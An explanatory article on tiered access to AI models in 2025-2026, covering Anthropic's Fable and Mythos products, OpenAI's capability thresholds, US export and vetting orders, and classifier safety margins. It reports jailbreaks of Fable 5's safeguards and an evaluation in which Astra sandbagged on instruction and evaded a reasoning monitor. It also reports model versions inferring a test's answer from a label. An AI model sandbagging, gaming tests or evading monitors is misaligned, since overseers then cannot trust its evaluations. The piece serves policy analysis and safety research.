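# Tiered access to AI capabilities: who gets which models, chips and safeguards

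## What a tiered access regime is

Tiered access to artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of giving different AI capabilities to different classes of recipient. Companies and governments took it up in earnest in 2025 and 2026. On 9 June 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic put one AI model on sale as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, anyone could buy Fable 5, which ran with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When the classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 was the same model without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Both products had the same price, $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output.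 A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

A tiered access regime is a rule that sets which capabilities each class of recipient can get. A recipient class is a group of users who all get the same access, such as the public, approved hospitals or the intelligence agencies of one country. Releasing a model to everyone or to no one is not tiered access, because there is only one class. Some proposals order their tiers from least to most restricted. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three. Deliberately limited models for learning would be open even to anonymous users, stronger models for research would require registration and proof of identity, and frontier models (the most capable of their time) would go only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. The proposal would narrow access as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow,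 but it warns equally against locking down systems that pose little risk.

In practice, access tiers don't always form a single ranking from less to more access. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also planned a programme that would give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still on. A biologist in that programme and a network defender with Mythos 5 would each have access the other lacks, so neither would have a higher tier.

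### Why sort people and not just requests

The usual argument for tiered access starts from dual use. The most common version, given in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), is that the skill that lets a security team find and fix a software flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Suppose a bank and a criminal both ask a model to search the same code. The model finds a flaw and writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, to confirm that it is real. The bank then repairs the code, and the criminal runs the exploit. Until that last step their requests can be identical, so a classifier that works from the text has little basis for telling them apart. If it is strict enough to stop the criminal, it also blocks the bank. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes building safeguards that are both strong and precise enough as a major challenge, and the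 company says its general models block most security work. Knowing who is asking gives the developer information that the request does not contain.

States face the same difficulty with each other. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a dilemma for governments whose companies make frontier models, because the abilities that justify restricting these models are the ones their allies' defenders need. It proposes a scheme that would preserve access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries even when a government curtails access for everyone else.

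Leicht's essay *Cut Off* gives two commercial motives for restricting access, in addition to security. Developers want to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. They are also short of computing power. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, so a developer gains less from admitting another customer. I expect restrictions to outlast the danger that prompted them wherever these motives are strong. Leicht makes a similar point about governments, which may come to use control over access as leverage in trade or diplomacy.

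### What a supplier can hand over and what it can take back

The things a regime can tier differ most in whether the supplier can undo a mistake. A seller has no practical way to recall chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, once they have reached a buyer abroad. Governments therefore act beforehand through export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a global licensing scheme for chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The scheme, which is no longer in force, exempted sales to 18 close allies and partners (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

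A model's weights are harder still to contain. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight. Withdrawing the weights later does not affect copies already made.

Most customers of frontier models never hold the weights. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model over the internet and get answers back while the model stays on the provider's computers. Policy writers call this kind of controlled, revocable arrangement structured access. Access to rented computing is only partly revocable. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but it can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied out.

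Hosting also lets the provider make finer distinctions between customers, varying the strength of the safeguards, the date each customer gets the model and the permitted uses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already published its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security tools, may use it only on systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, and may not resell access.

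Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares hosted models with arms exports. A fighter aircraft is largely fixed on delivery, but the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The wording reflects the US legal concept of a deemed export, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. Anthropic could not readily cut off foreigners alone, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept an earlier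 preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

Revoking access, however, does not take back an exploit that a customer has already obtained, or answers that a rival has already collected for distillation. Providers partly make up for this by keeping records. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models by default, so that its staff can look back for attacks spread over many requests. The power to revoke access reassures providers but worries customers, since a hospital or an allied ministry that builds its work on a hosted model can lose access overnight.

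### Who does the sorting

The developer is the obvious candidate to decide who gets access, because it runs the model and writes the terms. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the most advanced hacking capabilities of its Astra model. Developers and cloud companies can borrow banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a seller to establish who a customer is, and who is behind the customer, before serving them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that reserves such checks for users with high output needs.

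A cloud company that resells a developer's models, as Amazon does with some of OpenAI's security models, is well placed to make them because it holds the customer's account.

Governments can also decide who gets access, and not only by licensing exports. In late June 2026, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies can examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which are those the National Security Agency finds to exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability. The government gets access first, followed by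 selected companies known as trusted partners, and then the public.

Buyers also help decide who gets access. When OpenAI approves a company for Daybreak, the company's staff get access only after an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. An engineer's access may therefore depend on decisions by a government, a developer and an employer.

### Who may receive what in late 2026

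The table lists the main classes. Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red are OpenAI's two levels of approval for security work. Both make models refuse fewer requests, and Red does so on more models than Blue. The Mythos entries follow Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the autumn successor to Mythos 5.

| Recipient class | What it may receive | On what condition | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
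|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards; any open-weight model | An account for hosted models; none for many downloads | Hosted models yes, downloaded weights no |
| Individual security workers | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier OpenAI models (Daybreak Blue) | Aged 18 or over; identity and trust checks | Yes |
| Vetted defenders (organisations) | Claude Mythos 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 with looser classifiers; GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals and GPT-5.6 Cyber (Daybreak Red) | Application to each developer; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval | Yes |
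| Vetted life scientists | Claude Mythos 5.2 for biology | Application to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Yes |
| Trusted partners | Covered frontier models before public release | Selection under the US government's scheme | Yes |
| US government reviewers | Covered frontier models before trusted partners | Voluntary submission by the developer | Depends on the agreement |
| US defence agencies | Models for national-security work | Individual contracts with developers | Depends on the contract |
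| Allied governments and firms | Places in the developers' vetted programmes | Case by case, subject to US export orders | Yes, at short notice |
| Foreign buyers of advanced chips | The chips themselves | A US export licence where the rules require one | No |

The position of US allies is the least settled. In September 2026, Chicago Policy Review was still urging Washington to tell them what determines their level of access and what protects them from losing it abruptly.

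### The standing objections

Critics doubt that tiers can keep capabilities restricted. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. If outsiders find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the public has something close to Mythos 5. Before the launch, testers in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic concedes that preventing them entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. People can also avoid the restrictions without a jailbreak by using open-weight models. RUSI finds that some of these are closing in on frontier systems in tests of hacking skill, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest exploitation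 work. Leicht estimates that the fastest followers are six to nine months behind. On these figures, a tier provides lead time, the months between a capability's first restricted use and its availability to anyone. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much defenders can repair in those months, which varies from one kind of danger to another. Software makers can send out a patch in days, but nobody can build human immunity to a new virus that quickly.

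The charge of unfairness is harder to answer with engineering. Leicht foresees a world of "frontier haves and have-nots", in which some countries are richer and safer because their firms and security agencies have better models. The first Mythos partners were a limited selection of US-based corporations. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, which partly answers the complaint. Access also depends on size. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, a test that a large vendor passes more easily than a two-person consultancy. Outsiders do benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, as defenders of tiering can point out, but this does not help a small firm with the flaws in its own code.

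Tiered access also gives power to whoever decides which organisations get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the Mythos preview. A security company without access may have to compete against rivals that have it. The problem remains when the government chooses instead. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found companies eager to join the trusted partner programme but unsure how it worked. RUSI's analysis accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects to the lack of accountability: who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded party has. It contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, under which officials may also demand access to a model, but using powers set out in a public statute.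 A company on the wrong side of a classified threshold cannot check whether the government applied it correctly.

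## How a capability is judged too dangerous for general release

Governments and developers use three kinds of threshold to decide which models need restricted access. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. A developer's capability threshold is based on tests of what the model can do, which the developer chooses and runs. The American executive order of June 2026 added the government's own classified test. How far any of these thresholds can be trusted depends on whether it tracks the danger a model adds beyond existing tools, whether an outsider can check the result, and whether a developer can stop just below it.

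### Counting the operations used in training

A compute threshold is a limit on the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. The diffusion rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's licensing scheme for chips, also controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish them) if training had used 10^26 operations or more. Reaching that total would take about 116 days with 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, and less than 12 days with 100,000 of them.

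Training compute is a convenient measure for a regulator because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, and the company renting out the chips can estimate it too. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) treated it as a red flag when a cloud company helped a customer from outside a list of close allies train a model above a compute threshold, and expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

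But training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, and two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. The threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of training methods becoming three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more harmless models cross the same threshold. The Commerce Department made its threshold adjustable, but to adjust it sensibly, officials would have to test what models on either side of it can do.

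Some developers still accept compute as a starting point. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with a company-size test of more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. It conceded that dangerous models may eventually need less training compute, and that a capability threshold might then make more sense.

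### Levels that developers set for themselves

A capability threshold is a written description of something a model might be able to do, with duties that apply once it can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons and none for hacking.

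| Field | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Critical: without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
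| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | Non-novel weapons: it significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Novel weapons: it substitutes for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |

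Hardened systems have extra defences against attack. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law. This matters because Anthropic's best-known access tiers, Fable and Mythos, differ mainly in their hacking safeguards.

Descriptions like these are too general to apply directly, so OpenAI attaches tests to them. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. For the High level in biology, OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory know-how, and its four tests ask models to troubleshoot experiments. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September.

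| Test for the High level in biology | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors planted in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors planted in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

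The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. The last column adjusts for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions and a refusal might hide knowledge. Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after this adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. In the tests for the Critical level, a model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how single mutations change a protein's function. Astra missed all four thresholds. On the protein test it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set three of these thresholds, and says setting them was difficult. Anthropic similarly placed its Mythos 5.1 model above the lower biological threshold and below the upper one "with some uncertainty".

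### The Astra finding

OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence to judge whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level. Its earlier models had reached only High. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, its first model to do so.

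The benchmark results were high but hard to interpret. ExploitBench asks models to attack a browser component through 41 known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected Astra was partly relying on memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 flaws made public after its knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

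Supervised attacks on real software gave more telling evidence. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, but were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

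Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. In its main test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, so both findings can be right. They show how much the Critical level depends on the words "many" and "hardened". One browser and one operating system are a small sample of critical systems, and OpenAI seems to have interpreted its definition cautiously. A company with the same evidence but a tighter schedule could have called the model High.

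Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, then released the model with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

### The government's classified benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs three departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They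 must consult White House officials and the government's standards institute, NIST. The Director of the NSA makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

Read strictly, the determination concerns where the threshold lies, and the section does not name the official who judges each model. Most commentators think the Director both sets the threshold and judges each model. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Developers who take part can ask whether a model is covered.

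The order did not define the category, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress, and gave officials until 1 August to do so. The White House showed companies the resulting framework that month but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed at the meetings, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. National security risks could also include dangers other than hacking, such as biological weapons, although the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

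The framework explicitly exempts open models, and nothing in it may be read as restricting them once developers have released them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the vetting would focus on the leading products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason for the exemption is that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, so a new danger is likely to appear first in a model that the review covers. The administration also worries that heavy regulation would cause the United States to lose ground to China. But published weights cannot be recalled, so the framework exempts the releases where a mistake is hardest to undo. If open models trail closed ones by six to nine months, as Leicht estimates, an ability that brings a closed model under review could appear in an exempt one within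 a year.

### Danger compared with what

Unlike a compute threshold, OpenAI's criteria compare a model with earlier tools. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the attacker could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Its High level in biology likewise measures a model's help against unlimited access to 2021 tools. Anthropic's upper biological threshold uses as its baseline a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

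If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous model without any single step looking dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes less useful for tiering as it ages. Restricting a model denies excluded users only what they can't get elsewhere now, and by late 2026 that is much less than a comparison with 2021 suggests. Both companies make some allowance for what rivals already offer. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, keep its own protection stronger than the rival's, and find that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a risk report if the argument that rivals' models already pose the danger plays a major role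 in the decision.

The government's "state of the art" condition is a rough test of how much danger a model adds to what already exists, since a model that trails the field probably adds little. But the test depends on a model's rank, and the second-best model in 2027 may be far more dangerous than the best model in 2026.

### Who can check the result

Outsiders can see much of how OpenAI reached its Astra finding because it published the wording of its levels, many of its scores and Irregular's less favourable results. The company makes the decision itself internally. A committee of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers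 models past its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

Outsiders can see much less of the government's test. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) contrasts it with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records. The order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Hickok also cites news that the administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

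The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA Director's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, Pentagon contracts and cybersecurity experience, and they have no stake in the verdict because they take no money from AI developers. The federation considers the extra time and expense manageable. The plan would probably catch technical errors, but it is weaker as a check on the government, because the Pentagon pays these centres and is also the NSA's parent department.

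There is a serious case for secrecy. Hickok accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy can also make scores more reliable. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was suspect because the flaws were public. Some tests can't be published safely. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, the software's makers knew about only one of the flaws. These arguments justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the standard, the number of tests or how often the testers disagree. OpenAI published the definition it judged Astra against while keeping the names of the browser and operating system secret.

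### Stopping short of the line

Compute thresholds are the easiest to evade. A developer can end a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, or use distillation to pass a larger model's abilities to a smaller one with a fraction of the compute. Anthropic's added test of revenue and spending would make it harder for a large company to avoid coverage by shortening a training run.

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change their wording or the tests for them. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying the new version better matched the danger it had in mind. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical biology tests in the same document that placed Astra below the Critical level. Its reasons look sound, since some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the software that one test had a single right answer. Astra also scored below the old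 thresholds, but only OpenAI could decide when the tests needed changing.

A developer can also test half-heartedly. To prevent this, OpenAI's framework requires testing versions of a model that almost never refuse, with the best available tools, and treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model could also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model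 that sandbagged covertly.

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to build models that fall just below it. But the order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, so a developer that submitted several versions could learn roughly where the threshold is. Officials have reduced this opportunity by encouraging companies to submit models close to release. A company can also avoid the review entirely by not taking part or by publishing the weights.

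## How one model is offered in restricted and unrestricted versions

A developer that judges a model too dangerous for general release can still sell a restricted form of it through structured access, keeping the weights on its own computers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the reasoning four years before Fable and Mythos. Shevlane proposed treating AI software as a tool that people can use at arm's length, rather than only as information that a developer shares. The developer must then restrict what people do with the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought a cloud service suited both tasks better than software running on a user's own hardware.

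Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed this arrangement on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. More closed release makes misuse easier to control but concentrates power. Large companies were already keeping their powerful systems near the closed end of the scale.

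Solaiman's scale gives each system one level, but by 2026 developers were making many of their most important choices within a single level. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, both run on Anthropic's servers and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic can therefore make another version by switching off one classifier, without training another model.

### The path of one request

When a programmer asked Fable 5 to look for security holes in some code in June 2026, the programmer's account determined which model received the request and which classifiers screened it. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for network defenders, could send the same request to Mythos 5, but ordinary accounts could not.

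Next, a classifier checked the request. If the classifier did not flag it, the model began to respond, though it could still refuse, because Anthropic also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers also checked the model's output, since an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful answer.

In this case a classifier would probably have intervened early, because at launch Fable 5's hacking safeguards covered searching for flaws as well as writing exploits. The service would have passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and told the programmer it had done so. Anthropic chose this over a refusal because an answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful than none. The transfer prevents harm only if Opus 4.8 can't carry out the dangerous request either.

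The service then stored the exchange for the required 30 days. These records help Anthropic find both attacks and false alarms. The company promised not to train models on them, to log each time an employee viewed them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

Some business customers still objected to the storage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, described a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that keeps the records on cloud storage the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. That should catch a rogue employee, but it is a weak check if the company's managers are misusing the model. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which leaves no stored records for anyone to review.

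Anthropic first planned to hide one kind of restriction from users. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, quoted the company's explanation the day after launch. If someone used Fable 5 to help build rival frontier models, the service would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than refuse or transfer the request. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune reported a backlash, and within days Anthropic said that users would see whenever such a request was transferred to Opus 4.8.

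The share of traffic affected was tiny, but the critics had a good case. A user who knows about a transfer can rephrase the request, apply for a vetted programme or go to a competitor, but someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and build on it. The rule exposed honest researchers to such answers with no way to find out. There is an argument for secrecy, though, since a visible block helps a determined rival learn what triggers it.

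### Why a wider margin blocks more harmless requests

In effect, a classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. Since defenders and attackers often ask for the same things, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. Any threshold will therefore let through some harmful requests, block some harmless ones, or both.

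Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company decided which requests to block. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it can be more confident of catching the harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The invented figures below show the effect on 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

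| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, answered | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Wide margin | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The wide margin reduces the number of harmful answers from ten to one, but it also blocks 3,996 more harmless requests, or 444 for each additional harmful one it stops. About 8% of blocked requests are harmful with the narrow margin, and about 2% with the wide margin. These shares are low because 99.9% of all requests are harmless, so even a small error rate among them produces far more blocked requests than all the attackers do.

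A wide margin also limits what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks get a request only slightly past the classifier, where requests are usually among the probably harmless ones. An attacker has to get much further past the classifier to reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic's early data showed no transfer in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, but the rate differed by profession. A novelist might never see a transfer, while a biologist in June 2026 would have seen one on most questions about work. Results for the next version give another rough measure of how much the safeguards affect users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the gap of about five points probably comes mostly from safeguards being triggered during ordinary technical work.

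### What the Amazon researchers found

The US government's order of 12 June followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models already on the market. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

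The comparison shows that other tools could find the flaws in the report, but not what Fable 5 would have found if the researchers had used the same method on harder targets. The company that ran the comparison also had an obvious interest in the result. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a more serious account of the episode. In its account, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently obtaining information useful for attacks, and the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem.

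The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that before the order, Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, took its findings to the company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with US officials, though people familiar with the matter said he had raised concerns about frontier models in general. Agencies within the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days earlier. Officials who had already seen the model's safeguards were therefore no better prepared to judge how much one bypass mattered.

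Anthropic publicly objected that the response was disproportionate. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* quotes the company's warning that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The warning is hard to dismiss because Anthropic expects people to keep finding minor jailbreaks.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. It stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure doesn't cover other techniques. In the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't work out how many ordinary requests it blocks for each use of the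 technique it stops.

By Anthropic's own evidence, the fix made the public product worse in order to block something rival products already did. The fix makes more sense as a step towards getting the order lifted than as protection against hackers. Later in 2026 the company partly reversed it with Fable 5.1, which lets anyone search for software flaws but not write exploits for them.

### Scoring a jailbreak

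The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so developers couldn't tell which findings to fix first and governments couldn't tell when to act. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria for it.

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
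| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on a single prompt or within a try or two |
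| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is well known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets, while the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world trouble. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass scores low on capability gain. The published results are too limited to score it on the rest.

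The capability criterion depends on the date. IT Brief New Zealand explains this with the draft's example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found Log4Shell before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it now gives them nothing because ordinary scanners detect it. A criterion that changes over time is sensible for deciding what to fix now. It is less sensible for recording how well a safeguard works, because the same hole would score lower every year as rival models improved, even if nobody repaired it. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools avoids this problem.

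The companies drafting the scale also sell the models, which is another weakness. A shared scale would still have helped in June, because Anthropic, Amazon and the Commerce Department would at least have had to say which criterion they disagreed about.

For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic said it would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Outside researchers can submit hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises this programme because anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with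 Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. But Anthropic pays nothing for reports, and the programme excludes jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most other laboratories exclude all jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

### Narrowing the filters in biology and hacking

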